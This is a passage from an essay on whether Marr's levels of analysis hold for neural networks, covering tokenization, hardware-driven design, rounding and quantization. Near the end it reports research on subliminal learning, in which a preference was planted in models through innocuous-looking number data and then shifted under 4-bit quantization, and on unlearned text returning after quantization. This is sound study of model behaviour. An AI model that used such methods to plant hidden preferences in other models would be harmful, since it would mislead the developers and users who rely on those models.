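In "The capital of France is Paris", the last token is " Paris", including the space. If a prompt ends at "is", the model can produce that token. If the prompt ends with a space after "is", the space becomes a separate token, and " Paris" would add a second space. The model then has to produce "Paris" without a space, but this sequence almost never appeared in training because the tokenizer would have joined the space to the word. A separate space token more often came before something else, such as a number or more spaces, so the model may continue oddly.

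A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens rather than directly to text. If it assigned them to text, the extra space would make little difference. Suppose that after "is" the text continues with a space 98 per cent of the time and with " Paris" 80 per cent of the time. By the rules of probability, "Paris" should then follow "is" and a space with probability 0.80/0.98, or about 82 per cent. Training does little to enforce this rule at boundaries the tokenizer rarely produces.

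The same problem occurs whenever a prompt stops partway through what would normally be one token. Zheng and colleagues call it the partial token problem and cite several studies that found it in leading models. DeepSeek's developers tried to reduce it for punctuation by randomly splitting some tokens that contain punctuation during training. Another remedy, "token healing", removes the last few tokens of the prompt and lets the model regenerate them. Trailing spaces matter most when a program uses a model to continue a text directly. In a chat, markers separate the user's message from the reply, so the reply does not begin in the middle of a word.

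### Unusual divisions of the same text

Although models almost never produce non-canonical tokenizations, many can read them. Zheng and colleagues tested three models fine-tuned to follow instructions on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, reading and mathematics. They split each prompt either randomly into smaller tokens than usual or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

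| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4 per cent | 90.8 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7 per cent | 79.4 per cent |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1 per cent | 62.0 per cent |

These averages somewhat overstate the models' tolerance, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. When text was split into single characters, OLMo's score on the four-option MMLU questions fell from 59.5 to 30.4 per cent. It kept 51 per cent of its score, but only about 16 per cent of its advantage over guessing. Qwen's score fell from 71.7 to 64.4 per cent, which left 84 per cent of its advantage, so it tolerated the change much better than OLMo did.

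On average, scores fell less for free-form answers than for multiple-choice ones, though OLMo's score on GSM8K still fell from 73.9 to 38.1. The models wrote their answers with normal tokens, and the researchers suggest that having this recent, correctly divided text to continue from helped them.

Splitting text into single characters improved Llama's performance on some tasks. Its accuracy at identifying what a piece of program code does rose from 68.6 to 82.9 per cent, and its success at inventing phrases to fit an acronym rose from 49.7 to 57.4 per cent. However, its score on CUTE, a benchmark of operations on letters and words, fell by 15.3 points, so splitting text into characters does not always improve performance on tasks about letters.

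The tolerance appears during instruction tuning. Before tuning, models answered in garbled text such as "Yoou" and "haviin", although the Llama model could repeat an unusually divided word almost as well as it could afterwards (90.8 against 92.0 per cent). Both versions did little better than chance when asked to choose between a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models understand the words but take them for misspellings. An untuned model continues in the same style, while a tuned one has learned to reply fluently whatever the request looks like. When the researchers tuned a small model without marking where the request ended and the reply began, its output remained garbled.

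### How early layers rebuild words

A network has to combine the pieces of a divided word to understand it, a process called detokenization. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied this mainly in Llama-2-7B by splitting words that normally form one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with every embedding in the vocabulary. By layer 15 of 32, the closest embedding was the original word's more than 80 per cent of the time.

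Words that are always split into several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, the team took the vector at the word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the original tokens for 64 per cent of the words, so for those words a single vector contained the whole word. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's vector worked.

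The network seems to do this in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the pieces before it, but this attention then drops by up to 90 per cent. Feed-forward blocks then add vectors that resemble the whole word. When the team removed those additions, recovery of the whole word fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number at random had little effect. When country names were split in two, accuracy in naming their capitals fell from 88 per cent to 41 per cent without the word-like additions, and to 74 per cent after random removals.

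Feucht and colleagues found a complementary effect when they trained simple classifiers to identify nearby tokens from a vector. At the last piece of a word, the classifiers could soon no longer identify the earlier pieces, or even that piece itself. The network may have overwritten the pieces with the word, though it could also have stored them in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. The team describes its evidence for an internal vocabulary as preliminary. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found signs that a model combines pieces into words, using only the model's weights.

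Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, provide the most direct test. Llama-2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". In the second of the model's 32 layers, they copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. The vector for "error" then moved towards "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, this change closed 53 per cent of the gap to a full reconstruction. For pairs that shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53 per cent.

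Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last one. Kaplan and colleagues described the second step as looking up a word. Busigin and Pinter dispute this because strengthening or weakening the block's output changed the result smoothly, whereas they would expect a lookup to produce a sudden jump. They found the same two stages in twelve models.

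Their results also show that some divisions of a word mislead the model. When "advanced" is divided as "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts words such as "technology". When it is divided as "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word. Most divisions may be harmless, but the harmful ones also explain why some normal tokens failed when Tang and colleagues deleted merge rules.

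### Models without a tokenizer

Byte-level and character-level models read text as individual bytes or characters instead of using a learned vocabulary. Larni and colleagues cite two older models of this kind, ByT5 and CANINE, as more robust on character-level tasks, but note that most deployed models still use tokenizers. Zheng and colleagues fed single characters to an ordinary model, which only roughly approximates a character-level model because the ordinary model's weights were trained on larger tokens.

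The main obstacle to reading single characters is the extra computation. Larni and colleagues measured 3.2 characters per token on English words, and at that rate a text becomes about three times as many tokens when split into characters. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so it makes about ten times as many comparisons. MEGABYTE, a byte-level design from 2023, reduces the computation by grouping bytes into patches. Singh and Strouse suspect that such schemes will have their own biases. For instance, a patch boundary in the middle of a number could cause the same misalignment as a token boundary.

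### Which level the tokenizer belongs to

One argument for calling the tokenizer an implementation detail is that developers use it to represent text as shorter sequences, which reduces computation. Singh and Strouse suggest that OpenAI chose three-digit groups for the same reason. A tokenizer also loses no text, and users neither see it nor choose it. Qwen tolerates unusual divisions, which suggests that much of a model's behaviour does not depend on exactly where the boundaries fall.

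The case for the algorithmic level comes from Marr's account of a representation as a system for making certain information explicit, usually at the expense of other information. In his example, Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, while binary numerals make it easy to see whether it is a power of two. Tokens make common strings explicit, but the model has to recover their letters. In the addition above, grouping digits from the right puts those of equal place value together, unlike grouping from the left, so the two groupings require different steps.

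If the tokenizer is an implementation detail, behavioural independence fails badly on some tasks. With the same weights and the same text, accuracy was 36.5 per cent with one grouping into tokens and 70.2 per cent with another, a far larger difference than server load caused in average scores. We would also need a fact about implementation to explain why GPT-3.5 got the fourth digit wrong.

If the tokenizer belongs to the algorithm, these results are the expected effects of changing the representation and are not evidence against behavioural independence. In that case they are relevant to independence in discovery, because developers chose the tokenizer to save computation. This is consistent with Marr's view, since he expected the available machinery to influence the choice of algorithm.

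Tokenization is better assigned to the algorithmic level than to the implementation level. Exact arithmetic would remove every effect of rounding, but the digits would still be misaligned. The weights also depend on the vocabulary, because each row of the embedding table belongs to a particular token. By contrast, an operator can change a model's number format or kernel without retraining it. A developer's reason for choosing a representation does not change what it makes explicit. For example, Roman numerals would be awkward for multiplication even if people had adopted them only because they were easy to carve in stone.

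## How hardware influences which algorithms succeed

Developers use tokenizers partly to save computation, and how efficiently a model runs on the available processors has influenced many other parts of its design. If levels of analysis were independent in discovery, researchers could judge algorithms without considering those processors.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an algorithm's success often cannot be separated from the hardware and software available to run it. Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Good ideas can also fail because they don't suit what exists.

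Her earliest example is the analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precise enough. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas about a century later, when they had electronic components to test them with.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation in the 1960s, reinvented it twice, and by 1989 had used it to train convolutional networks. Deep networks became widely accepted only about three decades after most of these components existed. Hooker attributes much of the delay to general-purpose processors (CPUs), which handled instructions largely one at a time and fetched data through a narrow channel to memory. GPUs, developed for graphics and video games, were much better at multiplying matrices. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores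 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software and economics also favoured alternatives to neural networks. The programming languages LISP and Prolog suited symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as logical rules, and several special-purpose computers of the 1980s were designed to run such programs. Companies had little reason to develop chips for neural networks while general-purpose processors were improving quickly. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop.

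### Testing whether a better idea lost

An idea's slowness on existing machines does not show that it was better than the idea that won. Let q(A, H) be the quality that algorithm A reaches on hardware H within a fixed budget. A stronger case that B lost to A because of hardware would show that

q(A, H₁) > q(B, H₁), but q(B, H₂) > q(A, H₂),

where H₁ is the hardware researchers had and H₂ is hardware they could have built with similar effort. Without that last condition, almost any idea could claim to have lost unfairly.

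Neural networks did poorly on CPUs and then overtook their rivals on GPUs, which is fairly good evidence that hardware influences which algorithms succeed. But larger datasets became available in the same period, so the processors were not the only change.

Capsule networks are a much weaker example of hardware determining an algorithm's success. They are image-recognition networks designed to represent rotation and the spatial relations between parts better than convolutional networks do. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. This shows that the idea was hard to explore, but not that it would have succeeded on a suitable chip. Hooker takes no position on that, and she concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have performed on different hardware.

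*Salca* (2026) comes closer to a test by designing a chip for sparse attention, which reads only the earlier tokens that seem relevant. Those tokens are scattered through memory, and the method lowered throughput on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The proposed chip ran the method 7.1 times as fast as the GPU in one setting and 5.3 times as fast in another, with accuracy losses of 1 and 2 per cent. These figures are for a design that nobody has manufactured. A dedicated chip could also speed up ordinary attention, so the ratios alone do not show that sparse attention would be faster than ordinary attention on dedicated hardware.

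*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear recent case of hardware ruling out a more accurate number format. The AI company DeepSeek tried LogFMT, an 8-bit format whose values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. It tested the format's accuracy separately from its speed, in simulations on models with about 7 billion weights, and LogFMT gave better training accuracy than the two standard 8-bit floating-point formats. But converting numbers to and from LogFMT on DeepSeek's GPUs could add 50 to 100 per cent overhead to sending data between them, so the company did not adopt it.

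### Operations per byte

A GPU can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from its main memory. How well an algorithm suits the GPU therefore depends largely on its arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. An operation takes at least as long as the larger of

operations / calculation speed and bytes / memory bandwidth.

Calculation and data movement take equal time when the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, equals the chip's calculation speed divided by its memory bandwidth. *Mamba-3* (2026) gives this balance point as about 295 operations per byte for BF16 matrix multiplication on Nvidia's H100. Below it, memory bandwidth limits the speed and some of the arithmetic circuits sit idle.

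Suppose a program multiplies a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in BF16, first by another matrix of the same size and then by a single vector. Each number takes two bytes, and in the best case each crosses the memory channel once.

| | Matrix × matrix | Matrix × vector |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2 × 4,096³, about 137 billion | 2 × 4,096², about 34 million |
| Bytes moved | 3 × 4,096² × 2, about 101 million | about 34 million |
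| Operations per byte | about 1,365 | about 1 |

The first product can keep the H100's arithmetic circuits fully busy, while the second uses about 0.3 per cent of their capacity. At these limits, the matrix product performs 4,096 times as many operations but takes only about 14 times as long.

During training, a transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, so each weight matrix multiplies a large matrix with one column per token. An older recurrent network processes one token at a time, so its weight matrices multiply much narrower matrices unless it trains on many texts together. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute a substantial part of the success of transformers and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won wide attention in 2012, to how well dense matrix multiplication suits GPUs.

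Transformers suit GPUs much less well when they generate text. With a single request, each weight matrix multiplies one vector, and *Learning to Formulate* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth alone determines how long this takes. Batching raises the arithmetic intensity, and in the example above, a batch of about 345 requests would reach the H100's balance point. Batching does not help attention in the same way, because each request has its own key-value cache. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) compared several recent models and found that only prompt processing exceeded a GPU's balance point, while every stage of generation fell well below it.

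*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that researchers may be neglecting text diffusion, which revises a whole passage over several rounds, because it lacks efficient hardware. But text diffusion processes many tokens in each round, so it uses matrix-matrix products even for one user. These products have relatively high arithmetic intensity, so GPUs may not be a bad fit for text diffusion.

### FlashAttention and memory traffic

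FlashAttention (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reduces the memory traffic of attention without changing the function that attention computes. For a text of N tokens, standard attention calculates an N × N table of scores, writes it to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes the result, and reads that again to form the weighted sums. FlashAttention instead divides the calculation into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory next to the GPU's cores. On an A100, that memory is about ten times as fast as the main memory, but each processor has only 192 kilobytes of it.

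The difficulty is that the softmax needs the highest score and the sum of exponentials over all tokens, which a program working on one block does not yet know. FlashAttention keeps a running maximum m and a running sum ℓ, and corrects the sum after each block:

new ℓ = e^(m − new m) × ℓ + e^(block m − new m) × block ℓ.

If the first block has scores 1 and 3, its maximum is 3. Subtracting the maximum from each score and summing the exponentials gives e^−2 + 1 = 1.135. If the second block has scores 2 and 5, the maximum becomes 5. The program multiplies the old sum by e^−2 to get 0.154, then adds e^−3 + 1 = 1.050 from the second block. The total is 1.203, the same as if it had processed all four scores together. The program rescales the weighted sum of values in the same way, so it never has to store the full table.

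On a medium-sized GPT-2 model, FlashAttention did 13 per cent more arithmetic than standard attention, because it recalculates some values during training instead of storing them. But it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3 and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The two methods give the same results in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ, as the GPT-2 training failures showed.

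This kernel also changed how attention algorithms compared in speed. Researchers had proposed many approximate forms of attention that needed fewer operations, but Dao and colleagues point out that these often ran no faster because their designs did not account for memory traffic. FlashAttention was faster than every existing method they tested for texts of up to 512 tokens, and some approximate methods overtook it only beyond about 1,000. A speed comparison between exact and approximate attention could therefore have a different result after FlashAttention appeared, even though the equations for both were unchanged.

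New chips can shift the bottleneck again. As matrix products become faster, the softmax between them takes up a larger share of the time (*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, 2026). FlashAttention-4, written for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, therefore computes some of the softmax's exponentials with a polynomial approximation instead of the hardware's exponential function (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Nvidia's later B300 speeds up the same step in hardware, as each of its processors can start 32 exponentials per clock cycle, compared with 16 on the B200 (*FLAMIA*, 2026).

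### Architectures designed around the chip

Other designs change the function itself. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, replace attention with a state of fixed size, which the network updates at each token. In simplified form, the update is

h_t = a_t × h_(t−1) + b_t × x_t,

where x_t is the input and h_t the new state. Earlier models of this kind used the same a and b for every token, so a program could calculate all the outputs with a convolution, which GPUs run efficiently. Gu and Dao let a and b depend on the input, so that the network can choose what to remember. This improved its performance on language but ruled out the convolution.

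They recovered the speed with a parallel scan, which relies on the fact that two updates in a row have the same form as one:

h_2 = (a_2 × a_1) × h_0 + (a_2 × b_1 × x_1 + b_2 × x_2).

The GPU can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so it reaches the state after 1,024 tokens in ten rounds. It keeps the intermediate states in fast memory and writes out only the results. *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025), a survey, reports that this made the calculation 20 to 40 times as fast. Mamba began with a change that suited language but not GPUs, and it became practical because its inventors also found an efficient way to run it.

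Mamba-3, the 2026 successor to Mamba, was designed around a hardware problem. Mamba performs only about 2.5 operations per byte when it generates text, according to *Mamba-3*. *ReplaySSM* (2026) gives 1.25 for the related Mamba-2 with a 16-bit state, counting five operations for each value read and written back. Both figures are far below the 295 needed to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. Mamba-3 therefore does more arithmetic with each state value it loads, which improves the model without slowing generation because those circuits would otherwise be idle.

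Developers have also matched attention to particular chips. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes an attention design with an arithmetic intensity of 128, compared with 512 for DeepSeek-V3's attention. The lower figure is close to the balance points of Nvidia's A800 (156) and Huawei's 910B (175). *GQLA* (2026) describes attention that can run in two ways during generation, and compares both with the balance points of different chips.

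DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention shows how hardware can influence what a network reads. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, combine summaries of earlier blocks of tokens, the 16 blocks that matter most, and the latest 512 tokens. For a text of 65,536 tokens, one step of generation loads the equivalent of

4,096 summaries + 16 × 64 selected tokens + 512 recent tokens = 5,632 tokens,

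which is less than a eleventh of what full attention loads. The team selects whole blocks instead of single tokens partly because GPUs read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data. There was also a reason unrelated to hardware, since neighbouring tokens tended to have similar attention scores.

The team trained two models with 27 billion weights, one with sparse attention and one with full attention. The sparse model scored slightly higher on average over nine general benchmarks (45.6 against 44.3 per cent), and its attention kernels ran up to nine times as fast in the forward pass on long texts. One pair of models is weak evidence that sparse attention learns better, but it makes a large loss of ability unlikely. The team also rejected grouping similar tokens into clusters because of the overhead, the uneven load on the GPUs and the constraints on training, rather than because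 of how well the model learned. They rejected two other methods because those gave a higher training loss.

Hardware shaped DeepSeek-V3's routing rule more directly. The model has 256 experts spread over eight servers, or nodes, and sends each token to eight of them. GPUs within a node can exchange about 160 gigabytes per second, but a connection between nodes carries only about 40. The developers therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four nodes. Within a node, the GPUs pass the token on through their faster links, so the limit halves the worst-case traffic between nodes. If a token's eight best experts are on six nodes, the model has to replace some of them, which can change its output.

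Zhao and colleagues present this rule as an adaptation to the H800, a version of the H100 whose links within a node Nvidia slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations. But the rule reduces traffic between nodes, so it could have been worthwhile with the faster links too.

### Chips that follow the models

Algorithms also influence chips. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit multiplications, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 per cent relative to BF16 in tests on two smaller models. This was difficult on the GPUs because their matrix circuits kept only 13 fraction bits when adding 8-bit products. DeepSeek also gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so the GPU had to move partial sums to other circuits to apply the scales. Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers for more precise addition and built-in support for block scales, citing Nvidia's Blackwell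 chips as an example that already supported block-scaled formats.

Hooker predicted in 2020 that chips would soon support quantization better, because developers agreed that it was useful. Chip manufacturers recover their costs only if a use lasts more than about three years, so they mostly optimise for established methods. This can reinforce an early advantage. For example, GPUs made large matrix multiplications attractive, and the popularity of these operations then justified building faster circuits for them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, partly to create demand for it.

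### When a program cannot leave its device

All of these algorithms could run on other digital machines, even if slowly. Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022 that a network could instead learn to use the unknown quirks of one physical device. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes him as saying the learned values would be "only useful for that specific hardware instance". Hinton called this "mortal computation" because the knowledge would be lost with the device. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, since the same weights can run on another copy of the machine.

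Kleiner distinguishes two readings of the idea. In the first, the device performs an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, so someone could in principle copy it by measuring the device precisely enough. In the second, the device does something no conventional program can do. The first reading is enough to explain the engineering results so far.

Backpropagation requires exact knowledge of the forward calculation, so it is hard to use on low-power analogue hardware whose behaviour nobody has modelled exactly. Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm partly for this reason, as *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains. The algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass, so it could train such hardware.

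Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, found a way to use backpropagation to train physical devices. They send an input and the current settings through the real device, measure the output and calculate the error. They then use an approximate digital model of the device to compute the gradient for updating the settings. Like the straight-through estimator in quantization-aware training, this method uses an imprecise gradient but measures the error on the real output.

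One of their networks passed laser pulses through a crystal five times to identify spoken vowels. It reached 93 per cent accuracy when they trained it on the device. When they trained the settings entirely in simulation and then transferred them to the device, accuracy was only about 40 per cent. The simulation was very accurate and included noise, but small errors built up over the five passes. Another network, which used a vibrating metal plate, recognised handwritten digits with 87 per cent accuracy, and one that used a transistor circuit reached 93 per cent. When the researchers removed the plate's contribution and retrained the remaining digital steps, accuracy fell close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so most of the network's accuracy had depended on the plate.

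In the vowel experiment, the settings did not transfer from a simulation to a device. To be mortal in Hinton's sense, they would also have to fail on a second device of the same design, as one might expect of Thompson's evolved circuit. More recent work still trains on the hardware itself. *Remotely programming the weights of a spintronic neural network* (2026) reports 100 per cent accuracy on a small task, telling two drones apart. An ordinary computer calculated the loss and selected which changes to keep.

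Engineers also try to make trained networks transferable to physical devices. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes simulating noise and drift during digital training so that the weights tolerate the physical device's imperfections.

A network built into a chip is not necessarily mortal, because its weights may still be copied to other hardware. The start-up Taalas has built a chip with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B wired in, which Wright, Wang and colleagues report is about ten times as fast as a GPU and uses about a tenth of the power. The chip can't be loaded with another model, but the factory can make more copies of it, and the same weights still run on GPUs. Wright, Wang and colleagues propose going further by using the physical behaviour of a material such as structured glass to perform nearly the whole calculation. So far they support this proposal with rough estimates rather than a working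 model of that size.

Pillow cites the philosopher Corey Maley's view that algorithm and implementation merge into one level in analogue computation. The physical networks support this only in part. Wright, Onodera and colleagues could describe the metal plate's effect as a controllable convolution, an algorithmic description that could also fit another device. But that description, like their simulations, omits some of the real device's behaviour, which training can use.

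### Finding an algorithm and explaining it

Hardware can influence which algorithms researchers find, and it can change what a given algorithm does. GPUs made deep networks practical to train without altering their equations. They also influenced the choice to have Native Sparse Attention read tokens in blocks, but a CPU running the same model would read the same blocks, apart from occasional differences due to rounding. Changing the kernel, however, can alter the output of a model whose design is already fixed. In a physical network trained on its own device, hardware has both effects, because the device's quirks help determine the settings and also produce the output.

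A defender of Marr can reply that his claim was about how to explain a system, so the history of an invention is irrelevant to it. We can explain how backpropagation works without knowing that suitable processors took decades to arrive. Marr's claim about hardware was also only comparative. In a passage that Pillow quotes, he wrote that the computations underlying perception depend "more upon the computational problems that have to be solved" than on the hardware.

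This reply works well for the hardware lottery, but less well for DeepSeek-V3's routing rule. The equations limit each token to experts on at most four nodes, and anyone who knows them can predict which experts a token will reach. But nothing about language explains why experts should belong to groups or why a token should be confined to four of them. The only explanation is the speed of the connections between servers. Marr could accept this, since he allowed for such influence, but it means that explaining why the algorithm has this form requires a fact about the hardware.

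## Whether these cases refute the independence of levels

A defender of independence can accept every measurement of how rounding, quantization and hardware affect networks and still deny that any of them counts against the view. Marr himself expected the machinery to influence the choice of algorithm and to explain some effects on its own. The dispute is therefore mainly about the stronger claims that an algorithm behaves the same on any adequate machine and that we can explain what it does without facts about the machine.

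### Malfunctions and abilities

One defence of independence is that the algorithm explains what a system can do, while the machine explains only where it falls short. Bechtel and Shagrir report that several philosophers, including Carl Craver, read Marr's computational level as describing idealized competence and the two lower levels as explaining actual performance. Bechtel and Shagrir prefer a different reading, but Marr did compare his computational theories with Noam Chomsky's notion of competence, which covers what speakers know about their language, apart from slips and memory limits.

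Many effects of rounding fit this defence. When a GPT-2 training run diverges, or when softmax collapse stops a network from learning, the network fails to do something its equations would allow.

Foerster's digit classifier does not fit, because underflow let it do better than its linear equations would allow. The limit follows from the equations, but explaining how the network exceeded it requires knowing how the machine does arithmetic.

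A defender of independence can reply that any system with a dead zone around zero could do the same, whatever produced the dead zone, and that this is a fact about algorithms. That is correct, but it explains only part of the ability. Predicting whether the network will work on another computer still requires knowing how that computer treats denormal numbers. Independence is therefore false as a general claim, though it may still hold for networks trained in the ordinary way, since the known counterexamples were built deliberately.

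Unlearning is harder to classify. Rounding to 4 bits explains why a model could reproduce passages of Harry Potter again after unlearning, but not why it had learned them. The developer would call this a malfunction, but someone who wanted the text would call it an ability, so the distinction depends partly on what people want from the system.

### Making the rounding part of the algorithm

One could also deny that the linear equations were ever the algorithm of Foerster's network. On this view, the algorithm is the floating-point program, including its rounding, and every machine that runs the program faithfully gives the same output. Sometimes this is the best description, as with the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained for their 4-bit format.

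As a general defence, however, it greatly reduces the number of machines that count as running the same algorithm. Only machines that produce the same bits would qualify, so the claim that they behave alike would be true by definition.

To fix the exact bits, the program has to specify how to group the terms of every sum. There are two ways to group three numbers in a fixed order and 4,862 ways to group ten. For the 2,048 products in one TinyLlama logit, the number of possible groupings has more than 1,200 digits. Many of these groupings give the same rounded total, but some don't. A server that changes kernels with its load could therefore switch algorithms in the middle of a reply, and two people running the same weights file on different GPUs could be running different algorithms. A very different machine could still run the same algorithm by imitating each rounding step, but many of the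 machines people use for the model would not.

The defence also makes general explanations harder to state. For example, grouping digits from the left makes addition harder for a language model whichever kernel it runs on. Stating this once, instead of separately for each floating-point program, requires a description that all the programs share. The obvious candidate is the network's equations without the rounding, but on this defence those equations are not the algorithm.

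Researchers can also move the boundary in the opposite direction. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) places individual neurons and circuits at the implementational level, where Hamrick and Mohamed placed GPUs. The trained weights are then part of the implementation, and the question becomes whether different networks can carry out the same algorithm. Either scheme can be useful, but if someone redraws the boundary after each counterexample, no experiment could count against independence.

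### Wording, competence and one-sided changes

The measurements best support the defence of independence that says implementation changes a model's wording but not its competence. For example, Qwen2.5-3B's programs differed between two number formats, but the two versions of a program nearly always had the same result, pass or fail.

Even rare changes can matter. If one answer in 1,000 switches between right and wrong, a service that answers ten million questions a day will have 10,000 such switches a day. But when the changes go equally often in both directions, the choice of machine affects who gets a wrong answer, not how many people do. Random sampling has the same effect, and few people would say that it changes a model's competence.

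Changes that mostly go in one direction are a more serious problem because they do not cancel. The return of unlearned text is one example. Masud and Shefa (*Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, 2026) found another while studying subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mention it. They instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained two other copies on those numbers alone. When asked for their favourite animal, these copies gave "panda" probabilities of 53 and 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for controls trained on numbers from a copy without the instruction.

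Quantization to 8 bits had little effect on the preference, but two 4-bit methods moved it in opposite directions. HQQ raised the probabilities to 61 and 67 per cent, and NF4 lowered them to 28 and 30 per cent, while the controls stayed at 17 to 18 per cent. The two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4 per cent. A developer who tested only the 16-bit model could not have predicted either result, and a benchmark of ability would probably not have detected the preference.

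Masud and Shefa also trained models on text that mentioned pandas openly, stopping when the preference was about as strong as in the subliminally trained models. With the same quantizers, these models stayed between 50 and 58 per cent. Many learned preferences may therefore be stable. The comparison does not show that subliminal training causes the instability, because the openly trained models trained for only 9 steps, against 342 for the others, and their weights changed less. The experiment covers one model and one harmless preference, so it shows that such shifts can happen but not how often they do.

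### Where idealization breaks down

The real-number network can be a legitimate idealization when rounding errors are too small to matter, just as physicists can ignore air resistance when they calculate the fall of a stone, though not of a feather. Bechtel and Shagrir already accept this for brains, since they hold that a neural system's match with what it represents always involves a great deal of approximation and idealization. For computers, we can often calculate how large the errors may be.

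If a machine adds n numbers one after another, a standard result in numerical analysis limits the error to about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error from rounding once. For 2,048 numbers in FP32, the limit is about 0.012 per cent of the sum of their sizes. In BF16 it is about 800 per cent, which guarantees nothing useful. Kernels that keep the running total in FP32 avoid this problem.

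Even a tight bound on the errors in the logits does not always determine which token the model outputs. If each logit is off by at most η, the top token is guaranteed to stay on top only if it leads by more than 2η. Once a token changes, the bound no longer limits how much the two answers can differ.

The calculation also assumes that no result underflows, because replacing a small number with zero is an error of 100 per cent. During training, small errors can also build up over many steps, as they did in the failed GPT-2 runs.

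The size of the errors may not be enough to predict behaviour. Masud and Shefa shuffled the errors that HQQ had introduced among the weights in each group of 64, which changed where the errors fell but not how large they were. They also tried reversing the sign of every error. Across the original errors, the reversed errors and four shuffles, the preference for pandas, measured relative to the controls, ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its 16-bit strength. Any guarantee based only on the size of the errors in each group would have to allow for that whole range.

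### Independence that engineers build

Engineers can also restore independence by removing the variation, as batch-invariant kernels do for server load at some cost in speed.

Integer matrix products also avoid the problem, because adding whole numbers is associative as long as the total fits. A product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so 2,048 of them add up to at most about 34 million. A 32-bit integer can hold about 2.1 billion, so every grouping gives exactly the same total. However, steps such as the softmax usually still run in floating point.

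The independence of levels can be real even if engineers have to work to produce it. Ordinary digital circuits also depend on such engineering, including the clock that Thompson's evolved circuit lacked. A critic who denies that engineered independence is real would have to deny that even a pocket calculator has it.

A better objection is that each repair covers only some kinds of variation, so a different GPU or number format may still change the reply. This defence therefore supports independence only for the machines and settings that engineers have made consistent and tested.

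### Causal abstraction as a measure

These defences work for some machines and purposes but not others, so it would help to measure how well a higher-level description holds. Geiger and others have developed a theory for doing this with neural networks, called causal abstraction, in work that includes *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Researchers using it test whether the description predicts what the network does, both when left alone and when someone changes a value inside it.

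The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record an internal value. They then run it on another input, the base, and replace the corresponding value with the recorded one. The higher-level description predicts what the output should be. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = correct predictions / number of swaps.

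*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a description with 100 per cent accuracy is an exact abstraction of the network, and that one with lower accuracy is an approximate abstraction. Asiaee (2026) likewise describes the accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

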